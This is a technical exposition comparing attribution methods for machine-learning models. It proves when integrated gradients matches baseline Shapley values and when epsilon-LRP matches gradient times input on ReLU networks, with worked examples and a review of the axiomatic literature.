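Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree on every additive model, where no feature's effect depends on another feature. They also agree on some models with interactions, the simplest of which is a product of features. With a zero baseline, occlusion and gradient times input instead assign the whole product to each factor.

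### Two routes from baseline to input

The baseline and the input can be seen as opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, so all the features change together. The baseline Shapley value follows the edges, switching one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. Each order of the features gives a different path along the edges, and the Shapley value averages over all of these paths.

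Both routes come from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how people should divide the cost of something they use together. Economists use the name Aumann–Shapley method for the diagonal route and Shapley–Shubik method for the averaged edge walks.

Paths for the product $ab$ can be compared with a drawing. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, consider paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with $a$ on the horizontal axis. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, so a small step in $a$ adds its width times the current height of the path to the attribution of $a$. The attribution of $a$ is therefore the area under the path, and the attribution of $b$ is the area above it. The diagonal halves the square and gives (1/2, 1/2). The path that raises $a$ first has no area under it and gives (0, 1), while the path that raises $b$ first gives (1, 0). The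 attributions from these two paths also average to (1/2, 1/2).

Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to integrated gradients by cutting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and computing a Shapley value for each step. Each random order of the steps gives a staircase path through a grid, and these paths concentrate around the diagonal as $m$ grows. For a smooth function, the sum of a feature's step values then approaches its integrated gradients attribution.

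On $ab$, $a$ gets 1/2 for any number of steps $m$. When $a$ takes any given step, $b$ is equally likely to have taken any number of its own steps from 0 to $m$, so on average $b$ is halfway. On $ab^2$, the attribution of $a$ is the average of $b^2$ over the levels $0, 1/m, \ldots, 1$, which is $(2m+1)/(6m)$. This equals the baseline Shapley value of 1/2 for a single step, falls to 5/12 for two steps and 0.35 for ten, and approaches the integrated gradients value of 1/3 as $m$ grows.

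### Why the routes agree on products

The general proof can start from a construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. It turns any game $v$ with $n$ members into a function on the unit cube:

$$F(z) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} z_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - z_i).$$

This is the expected value of the game if each member $i$ takes part independently with probability $z_i$. The function is multilinear, since each $z_i$ appears at most to the first power, and it equals $v$ at the corners of the cube. Sun and Sundararajan credit Owen with showing that the diagonal method applied to $F$ gives the Shapley value of $v$.

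To see why, let each member arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. At time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $z_i$ at the point $(t, \dots, t)$ is therefore the expected change in $v$ when member $i$ joins at that moment. Integrated gradients averages this derivative over $t$, which gives the member's expected contribution at a random arrival time. Random arrival times produce every order of the members equally often, so the average is the Shapley value. In the formula, a set of $k$ earlier members gets the weight

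$$\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{n-1-k}\, dt = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!},$$

which is also its weight in the definition of the Shapley value.

$v(S)$ is the model's output at one corner of the box between baseline and input. Rescaling the box to the unit cube changes neither method's attributions. If the model is multilinear, $F$ is the rescaled model, because the corner values determine a multilinear function. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value therefore agree for every input and baseline. Feng and colleagues prove the same result for a plain product by expanding the integral directly.

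If the model isn't multilinear, the baseline Shapley values still equal integrated gradients on $F$, but $F$ and the model differ inside the box. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ has the values 0, 1, 0 and 2 at the corners $(a, b) = (0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so $F = a + ab$. Integrated gradients on $F$ gives $a$ all of the first term and half of the product, so the attributions are (3/2, 1/2), which are also the neuron's baseline Shapley values. Integrated gradients on the neuron itself gives (4/3, 2/3).

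Sun and Sundararajan also prove that, on a multilinear function, any path along which no feature reverses direction gives the same attributions as some weighted average of the edge walks. For $ab$ on the unit square, a path with an area of 0.3 beneath it gives 0.3 to $a$ and 0.7 to $b$. So does an average with weight 0.3 on the walk that raises $b$ first and 0.7 on the walk that raises $a$ first. If the attributions must not depend on the features' labels, units or zero points, the weights must be equal, which gives the Shapley value.

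### A product of three factors

Sun and Sundararajan's main example is a firm that buys a quantity $a$ of a good from abroad at a price $p$ in foreign currency, with an exchange rate $c$, so it spends $a \cdot p \cdot c$. From one quarter to the next, $(a, p, c)$ changes from (4, 1, 1) to (5, 12, 1.5), and expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department influences $a$ and the procurement department negotiates $p$, so the firm might use the attributions to set bonuses.

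The quantity $a$ rises by 1, so integrated gradients gives it the average of $p \cdot c$ along the diagonal:

$$\int_0^1 (1 + 11t)(1 + 0.5t)\, dt \approx 8.58.$$

The baseline Shapley value of $a$ depends on $p \cdot c$ when $a$ changes, averaged over the six orders in which the features can change. This product is 1 in the two orders where $a$ changes first and 18 in the two where $a$ changes last. In the other two orders, it is 12 if $p$ has already changed and 1.5 if $c$ has. The average is $(2 \cdot 1 + 12 + 1.5 + 2 \cdot 18)/6$, which is again about 8.58. The table compares the attributions on which the two methods agree with those from multiplying each change by a derivative at a single point.

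| Method | $a$ | $p$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
| Baseline Shapley | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
| Derivative at the start | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Derivative at the midpoint | 8.13 | 61.88 | 14.63 | 84.63 |
| Derivative at the end | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |

Occlusion also gives 18, 82.5 and 30. A multilinear function is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, so undoing one change lowers the output by exactly that change times the derivative at the endpoint. The midpoint derivative would be exact for a product of two features. With three features, its total falls short of the change in output by a quarter of the product of the three changes, which is 1.375 here.

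The agreement also makes Shapley values faster to compute. For a general model, the exact calculation needs the output at all $2^n$ corners of the box. Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm for a product of $n$ features that computes each attribution in time that grows as $n^2$. For a sum of several products, they run it once per product and add the results.

In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) use the agreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values to approximate a Shapley value that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. Their game assigns to each set of features the average prediction over the records that resemble the target on those features. They extend this average to the whole cube by gradually reducing the weight of dissimilar records, and then apply integrated gradients. The extended average is a ratio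 of two multilinear functions and is not itself multilinear, but they prove that it is nearly multilinear over most of the cube if the number of features is large compared with the logarithm of the number of records.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in the part of the cube it covers, the average is typically already close to the target's prediction, and most of the change to be attributed happens outside it. Their experiment is better evidence. On particle-collision data with 16 features, the approximation ranked the features by importance nearly as well as the exact Shapley value did.

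### The theorem and its proof

Sun and Sundararajan prove that integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree for every pair of start and end points if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive function. For example, $3ab + a^4 + \sin b$ has this form, but $ab^2$ doesn't. The "if" part follows from the proof for products, the proof for additive models and the additivity of both methods.

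They also give a test for whether a function belongs to this class. For every two different features $i$ and $j$, it must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^2\, \partial x_j} = 0.$$

The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$ measures how strongly $x_i$ and $x_j$ interact. The test requires this strength to stay the same when either feature changes, although it may depend on other features. In $abc$, for example, $a$ and $b$ interact with strength $c$.

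The proof of the "only if" part begins with the case of two features. The diagonal divides the box into two triangles, one between the diagonal and each edge walk. By Green's theorem, which relates an integral around a region's boundary to an integral over its interior, the attributions from the diagonal and an edge walk differ by the integral of the mixed derivative over the triangle between them. The differences have opposite signs for the two walks, so the average of the walks matches the diagonal only if the mixed derivative has the same integral over both triangles.

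We now divide the box into four equal quarters. The lower-left and upper-right quarters are also boxes, and their diagonals make up the diagonal of the whole box, so the same equality holds in each. Subtracting these two equalities from the one for the whole box leaves only the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so the mixed derivative must have the same integral over both.

Since this is true of every box, moving a rectangle right by its width and down by its height never changes the integral over it. Repeating the move with smaller and smaller rectangles shows that the mixed derivative is equal at any two points on a downward-sloping line. Two such lines connect any two points in the plane, so the mixed derivative is a constant $k$. The function is therefore $k\,ab$ plus an additive function. With more features, the same argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed, which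 gives the test above.

### Functions with kinks

The proof assumes that the mixed derivative exists everywhere and is continuous, which is not true of a ReLU network. The mixed derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ is zero on both sides of the kink, so software that ran the test by differentiating would wrongly pass this neuron. The interaction is concentrated on the kink, where the derivative doesn't exist.

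Integrated gradients can also be undefined on such functions. Lerma and Lucas point out that $\max(a, b)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $a = b$, so the method is undefined on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The baseline Shapley value for the same two points is (1/2, 1/2). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with bounded slopes if the derivatives exist at almost every point of the path.

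A smoothing argument extends the theorem to ReLU networks. Suppose the two methods agree on a network for every pair of points where integrated gradients exists. They must also agree on a smoothed version, which averages the network's output over small random shifts of the input. By the theorem, the smoothed version is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive function. The network has the same form because it is the limit of the smoothed versions as the shifts shrink to zero. A ReLU network has no interactions inside a linear region, and a multilinear function without interactions in one region has none anywhere, so the network must be additive.

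A ReLU network can thus approximate a product closely without its integrated gradients and Shapley values agreeing exactly. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to simulated data from a function of eight features. Feature $x_1$ appeared only in the terms $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$, so its two attributions were identical on the true function, but they differed on the fitted networks.

### When the baseline stays fixed

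The condition that the methods agree for every pair of points is essential to the theorem. Consider $a^2b^2$, which is neither multilinear nor additive. From a zero baseline, both methods give half of the output to each feature at every input. From (1, 0) to (2, 1), however, the output rises from 0 to 4 and the methods disagree. For the baseline Shapley value, $a$ adds 0 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, which averages to 3/2. Integrated gradients gives it

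$$\int_0^1 2(1 + t)\,t^2\, dt = \frac{7}{6}.$$

The remainder goes to $b$, which gets 5/2 from the baseline Shapley value and 17/6 from integrated gradients.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that, for polynomials and a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides each term among its features in proportion to their exponents, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally. The two methods therefore agree at every input if and only if all the features within each term have the same exponent. Differences in one term can't cancel those in another at every input, because the terms contain different powers of the features. For example, the methods agree on $ab + a^2b^2$ but not on $ab^2$.

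Their example is $a^{100}b$, with each feature 2 above its baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the total, while integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of it to $a$. They call the equal division naive because $a$ enters the calculation a hundred times. But setting either feature back to its baseline removes the whole output, which is a reason to treat them equally.

On some functions, integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree only in the weakest sense, at a single input. Hama and colleagues prove that the two methods agree between opposite corners of the unit cube on any product $h(z_1)h(z_2)\cdots h(z_n)$ that applies the same differentiable function $h$ to every feature. Swapping two features changes nothing here, so both methods must give them equal shares. With $h(z) = e^z$ and two features, the methods agree from (0, 0) to (1, 1). From (0, 0) to (2, 1),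 the features are no longer symmetric, and the first feature gets about 12.72 from integrated gradients but about 11.88 from the baseline Shapley value.

### Computing Shapley values layer by layer

Even on a product, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree only when both are applied to the model as a whole. For $x_1x_2x_3$, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), both methods assign 1/3 to each feature. Deep SHAP, which chains attributions through the network, assigns 1/4 to $x_1$, 1/4 to $x_2$ and 1/2 to $x_3$ if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first.

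Each step multiplies only two numbers, and the methods agree on such a product, so the error comes from how the steps are combined. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the diagonal, $x_3$ has reached $t$, but the intermediate product $u = x_1x_2$ has reached only $t^2$. The correct share of $x_3$ is the average of $u$ as $x_3$ rises, which is 1/3. The step-by-step calculation gives 1/2 because it treats $u$ as an ordinary feature that rises at the same rate as $x_3$. Applying integrated gradients one step at a time gives the same wrong shares.

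In the expenditure example, the result would depend on the order in which the firm does the calculation. If it computes the cost in foreign currency first and then converts the total, the step-by-step attributions to $a$, $p$ and $c$ are 8.13, 61.88 and 16. If it converts the price first, they are 9.5, 61.88 and 14.63. The manufacturing department's share is about 17% larger in the second case, although the expenditure is the same. Chaining is harmless only in special cases, such as when all later steps are weighted sums.

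The choice of features can matter even when both methods treat the model as a whole. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser whose cost per click doubles, from 1 dollar to 2 dollars for search advertisements and from 1 cent to 2 cents for advertisements on other websites. Search clicks stay at 100, while clicks on other websites rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending increases by 299 dollars. If each kind of advertisement has its own features for price and clicks, the price rises account for 150.50 dollars of the increase. If the features are instead total clicks and average cost per click, the average cost falls from about 50 cents to about 4 cents, and the attribution to price is about −2,397 dollars. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree in both versions because spending is multilinear in either set of features.

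### Axioms that separate the methods

Outside the shared class, a user has to choose between integrated gradients and Shapley values. The axioms that usually justify Shapley values don't favor either one, because both methods satisfy completeness, additivity, the dummy axiom and symmetry. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that the function treats identically, if they have the same baseline and input value. Both methods also satisfy affine scale invariance, so changing a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the attributions.

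Only integrated gradients satisfies the proportionality axiom. This axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with $(a + b)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives (180, 36), in the ratio 5 to 1, while the baseline Shapley value gives (170, 46). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative attributions when moving features from the baseline towards the input can never lower the output.

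Their second characterization replaces proportionality with symmetric monotonicity. This axiom says that if one feature's derivative is never larger than another's in the box, its attribution per unit of change must not be larger either. In $(a + b)^3$ the two derivatives are always equal, so the attributions per unit must be equal too. Integrated gradients gives both features 36 per unit, but the baseline Shapley value gives 34 for $a$ and 46 for $b$. For functions with a convergent Taylor series, only integrated gradients satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. Another characterization for the same functions splits each term among its features in proportion to their exponents and requires the attributions to converge along with the Taylor series.

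These proofs replace earlier ones that had gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that integrated gradients was the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample, a path that is straight when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value, but generally bends otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the claim by adding affine scale invariance, which forces the path to keep the same shape in every box, and by requiring that no feature reverse direction. They also report criticism of Sundararajan and Najmi's proof that integrated gradients is unique, a proof that relies on a result about cost sharing.

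Sundararajan and Najmi single out the baseline Shapley value by demand monotonicity, together with linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and affine scale invariance. (Their proof also relies on cost sharing, so some of the same doubts may apply.) Demand monotonicity means that if a function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's input value must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this on $\min(a, b)$ with a zero baseline. At (0.5, 1) it gives $a$ the entire output of 0.5, but at (5, 1) it gives $a$ nothing, because $b$ is the smaller feature all along the diagonal. The baseline Shapley value of $a$ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley values at (5, 1), but the corner values give 1/2 for each feature.)

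The baseline Shapley value is also unaffected by any recoding that preserves the order of a feature's values, a property that Sun and Sundararajan call ordinal invariance. For example, if $b$ is positive, recoding it as $c = b^2$ turns the model $ab^2$ into $ac$. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes a third of the output to $a$ before the recoding and half afterwards, while the baseline Shapley value attributes half to $a$ in both cases.

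Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single method is best for every purpose, and concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. It makes most sense when the features are quantities of the same kind, such as pixel brightness, and much less sense when they are different kinds, such as age and income. Sundararajan and Najmi see another advantage of integrated gradients for images. With a black baseline, the diagonal passes through dimmer versions of the image, while the edge walks pass through patchworks of black and original pixels unlike any real photograph.

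## Proofs for ReLU networks: when relevance propagation equals gradient times input

On the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, gradient times input and epsilon-LRP both gave (2, 1). The two methods agree on every ReLU network, whatever its depth and biases, as long as the derivatives exist and $\epsilon$ is negligible.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, proved this equivalence for networks of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling. Ancona and colleagues also credit *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and Schütt, 2016). The more general proof by Ancona and colleagues turns epsilon-LRP into a gradient calculation with one factor changed, and that factor also explains what happens with other activation functions.

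### A backward pass with one factor changed

Suppose neuron $j$ has the weighted sum $z_j$, including its bias, and the output $y_j = f(z_j)$. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the epsilon-LRP rule becomes

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{y_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j,$$

where $y_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the layer below, or the feature $x_i$ at the bottom of the network. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, simplify the rule by tracking relevance per unit of output, $G_i = R_i / y_i$. Since $R_j = f(z_j)\,G_j$, dividing both sides by $y_i$ gives

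$$G_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\, G_j.$$

Ordinary backpropagation computes $D_i$, the derivative of the class score with respect to $y_i$, by

$$D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f'(z_j)\, D_j.$$

Both calculations start from 1 at the class score. The score's relevance is set to its own value, so the ratio of the two is 1, and the score's derivative with respect to itself is also 1. At the input layer, multiplying $G_i$ by $x_i$ gives epsilon-LRP, and multiplying $D_i$ by $x_i$ gives gradient times input. Epsilon-LRP is therefore gradient times input with each activation's derivative $f'(z)$ replaced by its output divided by its input, $f(z)/z$. This is Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 1.

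For ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, and so is the derivative. The two recursions are then the same, which proves the equality. (At exactly $z = 0$, neither the ratio nor the derivative exists.)

Shrikumar and colleagues reach the same result by tracing relevance through two layers. An active neuron's output appears in the numerator when the neuron receives relevance and in the denominator when it passes relevance on, so it cancels. Each path is left with the product of its weights, which is also the path's contribution to the derivative. Convolutions are weighted sums, so the proof covers them too. The result also holds for max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, because both methods send everything to the position that held that value.

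A small network with two hidden neurons shows the calculation:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 1), \qquad S = h_1 + 3h_2 - 1.$$

At (1, 1), $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and the score $S$ is 4. Epsilon-LRP divides the 4 into 2 for $h_1$, 3 for $h_2$ and −1 for the output bias. It then divides the 2 at $h_1$ into 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and −1 for the bias, and the 3 at $h_2$ into 3 for $a$, −3 for $b$ and 3 for the bias. In total, $a$ receives 5 and $b$ receives −2. The derivatives of $S$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $2 + 3 = 5$ and $1 - 3 = -2$. Both inputs are 1, so gradient times input gives the same attributions.

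### Where the bias goes

Summaries of this result often add the condition that the network has no biases. The condition is unnecessary, since the result holds for the network above, which has three biases. It may come from Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3, which states two equalities together. Only the second, between epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT, requires a network without biases.

The proof requires the denominator to contain the bias exactly once, because the activation function acts on that same sum. When Ancona and colleagues first define the rule, in their Equation 2, they mistakenly put the bias inside the sum over inputs, which adds it once for every input. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ at (1, 1), the denominator would then be $3 - 2 = 1$ instead of 2, and the attributions would be (4, 2). In a layer with 512 inputs, as in one of their networks, the bias would be added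 512 times. The proof in their appendix has the bias in the right place.

The relevance that the biases take also has a formula in terms of derivatives. Within a linear region, a ReLU network's score is a sum of terms that each contain one feature or one bias, so

$$S(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}.$$

The first sum is gradient times input and the second is the relevance of the biases. In the small network these are 3 and 1, which add up to the score of 4. Without biases, the second sum is zero and the attributions add up to the output. Biases therefore affect completeness, but the two methods give the same attributions with or without them.

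The share that goes to the biases can be rather arbitrary. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss networks that take DNA sequences as input, in which each position has four inputs, one for each letter, and exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a neuron has no bias and has weights 5, 6, 7 and 6 for A, C, G and T at one position. Subtracting 6 from every weight and adding a bias of 6 leaves the output unchanged for every real sequence. But the attribution of an observed G falls from 7 to 1, and the other 6 goes to the bias. Gradient times input changes the same way, because the two versions are different functions on inputs that aren't real sequences.

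*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) also leaves the bias out of the denominator, and adds a conservation law that makes the relevances in each layer sum to the output. The factor for each neuron is then $f(z)/(z - b)$ instead of $f(z)/z$. In the one-neuron example this factor is 2/3, which is why that rule gave (4/3, 2/3).

This factor can have the wrong sign or be very large. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - a)$ outputs 3 when $a$ is 0 and 2 when $a$ is 1. At $a = 1$, gradient times input gives $a$ an attribution of −1, but the rule without the bias gives it +2, because $a$ is the only input and receives all the relevance. In the small network, the contributions of $a$ and $b$ to $h_2$ are 1 and −1, so without the bias the denominator is zero. A stabiliser of 0.01 prevents division by zero, but the neuron then passes about 240 to $a$ and −240 to $b$, even though the network's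 score is 4.

Shrikumar and colleagues write that including the bias is necessary to conserve relevance, which is true only if the biases' shares count towards the total. If only the features' shares count, leaving the bias out conserves relevance. In a network with biases, a user must generally choose between relevances that sum to the output and relevances that equal gradient times input.

The equality also explains why LRP with the bias in the denominator gave the same attributions for Sundararajan and colleagues' two networks. Gradient times input depends only on the function, so epsilon-LRP with a negligible $\epsilon$ gives the same attributions for ReLU networks that compute the same function, wherever the derivatives exist. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites Sundararajan and colleagues' networks as evidence against LRP in general, but the criticism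 doesn't apply to this version of the rule.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

Shrikumar and colleagues state the equality for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at $z = 8$ its output divided by its input is 0.75, while its derivative is 0. This ratio and the derivative match everywhere only if the activation is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. The absolute value meets this condition, as does leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero.

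The tanh function passes through the origin but is curved. At $z = 2$, its derivative is about 0.07, while its output divided by its input is about 0.48. Epsilon-LRP therefore gives a nearly saturated neuron much more weight than gradient times input does. Near zero, both values approach 1, so epsilon-LRP stays well behaved on tanh networks.

Sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, don't pass through the origin. At $z = 0$ the sigmoid outputs 0.5 and softplus outputs about 0.69, so dividing the output by a small $z$ gives a large factor. For a sigmoid neuron, the factor is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and about −50 at $z = -0.01$, although the slope is close to 0.25 at both points. Only the stabiliser limits the factor. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP concentrated the attributions on a few pixels when they applied it to sigmoid and softplus networks that classify handwritten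 digits, and they suspect these large factors are the reason. The networks classified 98.6% and 98.8% of digits correctly, against 99.1% for the ReLU version.

Many ReLU classifiers end with a sigmoid or softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. The equality applies to the score before this step, and Shrikumar and colleagues compute gradient times input for that score. If a sigmoid turns a score of −2 into a probability of 0.12, starting epsilon-LRP from the probability instead of the score would multiply every attribution by $0.12/(-2)$, which reverses all the signs.

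In a classifier with several classes, relevance propagation can also start from the log odds of a class, $\ln(P/(1-P))$. Bassi and colleagues explain this quantity because background features can change a class's probability by changing the scores of other classes. They prove that if the stabilisers are zero, a standard LRP rule for the log odds gives the last hidden layer a relevance equal to its gradient times its value. If the layers below use ReLUs, the result is gradient times input for the log odds.

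Software can calculate epsilon-LRP for activations other than ReLU by changing the forward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) replaces an activation $g(z)$ with $z$ times the ratio $g(z)/z$ and treats the ratio as a constant during differentiation. Gradient times input on the changed network then gives the LRP result. For GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, the ratio needs no stabiliser because GELU is zero at zero.

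### When epsilon is not negligible

In practice $\epsilon$ is often large enough to matter. Bassi and colleagues derive its effect on a ReLU network. An active neuron's factor is no longer 1 but

$$\frac{z}{z + \epsilon},$$

and an inactive neuron's factor is still 0. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the factor is 0.99 for a neuron with output 1 and 0.5 for a neuron with output 0.01. If all neurons had the same output and all paths the same length, the effect would be to shrink the whole map. Since outputs differ, $\epsilon$ changes the attributions relative to one another, and can change their order. Consider

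$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + 110\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b/100)$$

at (1, 1). Gradient times input gives (1, 1.1). Epsilon-LRP with $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the hidden layer gives about (0.99, 0.55).

The same function can also be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + 1.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. The attributions are then about (0.99, 1.09), because the second neuron's output is now 1 instead of 0.01. A finite $\epsilon$ therefore makes epsilon-LRP depend on how the function is written as a network, even when the denominator includes the bias.

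Bassi and colleagues regard the damping as useful because gradient times input is noisy in deep networks and weakly active neurons contribute to the noise. They train image classifiers to ignore backgrounds by penalising attribution outside the object. In one test, the training photographs of dogs had a number in the background that indicated the breed. When they removed the numbers, a classifier trained with epsilon-LRP maps had an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. A version trained with gradient times input scored 0.55. They explain that the second version did not train effectively, so the experiment shows that the two kinds of map behave differently as training targets, but not which one describes a network better.

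The formula also makes epsilon-LRP easy to program. Bassi and colleagues change the backward step of each ReLU and leave the rest to standard differentiation software. This takes about a tenth as much code as their previous implementation, which had some 4,000 lines. Ancona and colleagues do the same for any activation in five lines, but their code adds $\epsilon$ without giving it the sign of $z$. This hardly matters for ReLU, but it makes the code divide by zero for a tanh neuron with $z = -\epsilon$.

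### Gamma, alpha-beta and composite rules

The name LRP also covers rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. Let $c_i = x_i w_i$ be the contribution of input $i$ to a neuron, and let $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ be its positive and negative parts. The gamma rule gives input $i$ the fraction

$$\frac{c_i + \gamma c_i^+}{\sum_k (c_k + \gamma c_k^+)}$$

of the neuron's relevance, and the alpha-beta rule gives it

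$$(1 + \beta)\,\frac{c_i^+}{\sum_k c_k^+} - \beta\,\frac{c_i^-}{\sum_k c_k^-},$$

where $\alpha$ stands for $1 + \beta$. The table applies them to $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a - b)$ at (1, 1), where the output is 2.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon-LRP, negligible $\epsilon$ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Gamma rule, very large $\gamma$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
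| Alpha-beta rule, $\beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The neuron has no bias and every row sums to its output, but only epsilon-LRP matches gradient times input. The gamma rule would also match if $\gamma$ were 0 or if no contribution were negative.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) writes these rules as modified gradients. The chain rule multiplies one matrix of derivatives per layer, and the paper replaces each matrix with one that contains the fractions above. Relevance passes through the activation functions unchanged, so the modification is in the weighted sums, whereas Ancona and colleagues put it in the activations. The two descriptions are equivalent for epsilon-LRP because Binder and colleagues track $R$, while Ancona and colleagues track $R$ divided by the neuron's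 output.

The matrices show how the alpha-beta rule differs from gradients. If a neuron's contributions are 1,001 and −1,000, its output is 1, and epsilon-LRP multiplies the relevance by 1,001 for one input and by −1,000 for the other. The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions by separate totals, so with $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 2 and −1. Binder and colleagues prove limits on the rule's attributions. Unlike the corresponding limits for gradients, these don't depend on the size of the weights, but they can still be loose. For $\beta = 1$ and $n$ layers, the possible range is $3 \cdot 4^{n-1}$, or 786,432 for ten layers.

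They also measured how much attributions vary when the input changes slightly. For each of 1,000 photographs, they averaged the attributions over 25 noisy copies, did the same with another 25, and compared the two averages. On the image network EfficientNet, the typical difference was about 1,480 times larger for gradient times input than for the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$. When they scaled the averages to a common length, the ratio fell to 6.5. Most of the first gap therefore comes from scale, in part because their LRP distributes a total of 1 instead of the class score. The remaining gap is large for two methods that people sometimes treat as interchangeable. In these experiments, they kept the biases in the forward pass and set them to zero in the backward pass of the alpha-beta rule.

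Composite rules use different LRP rules in different layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they produce maps more faithful to the model's behaviour than any single rule. Using a gamma or alpha-beta rule in even one layer generally makes the relevance differ from gradient times input. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tests settings by removing the most relevant parts of an image first and recording how fast the score falls. Results were worse when $\gamma$ was too low. In an example on a vision transformer, 10 was too low and 1,000 was suitable, whereas the basic rule has $\gamma = 0$.

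In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) derive gradients and the whole alpha-beta family from a two-player game on the network. Different methods correspond to different equilibria, so their attributions can differ despite the shared derivation.

### When DeepLIFT equals epsilon-LRP

DeepLIFT also fits the modified chain rule. Its factor for each activation is the Rescale multiplier,

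$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the neuron's weighted sum when the network runs on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and every activation satisfies $f(0) = 0$. The first layer's weighted sums are then zero on the baseline, and so are its outputs. The second layer receives only zeros, and the same holds all the way up. With $\bar z = f(\bar z) = 0$ at every neuron, DeepLIFT's factor becomes $f(z)/z$, which is the factor of epsilon-LRP. The last step multiplies by $x_i - 0$ in one method and by $x_i$ in the other, so the attributions are identical.

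This proof doesn't require the activation function to be piecewise linear, so it covers tanh as well as ReLU. For $\tanh(2a + b)$ at (0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1.5 and the output is about 0.905. DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP both give about (0.603, 0.302), which adds up to the output, but gradient times input gives about (0.181, 0.090). On a ReLU network without biases, these three methods and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all agree.

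Shrikumar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that DeepLIFT and LRP give "similar results" under these conditions, and Ancona and colleagues proved the exact relation. Their proof also gives a condition for epsilon-LRP to be complete, because DeepLIFT is complete on such networks.

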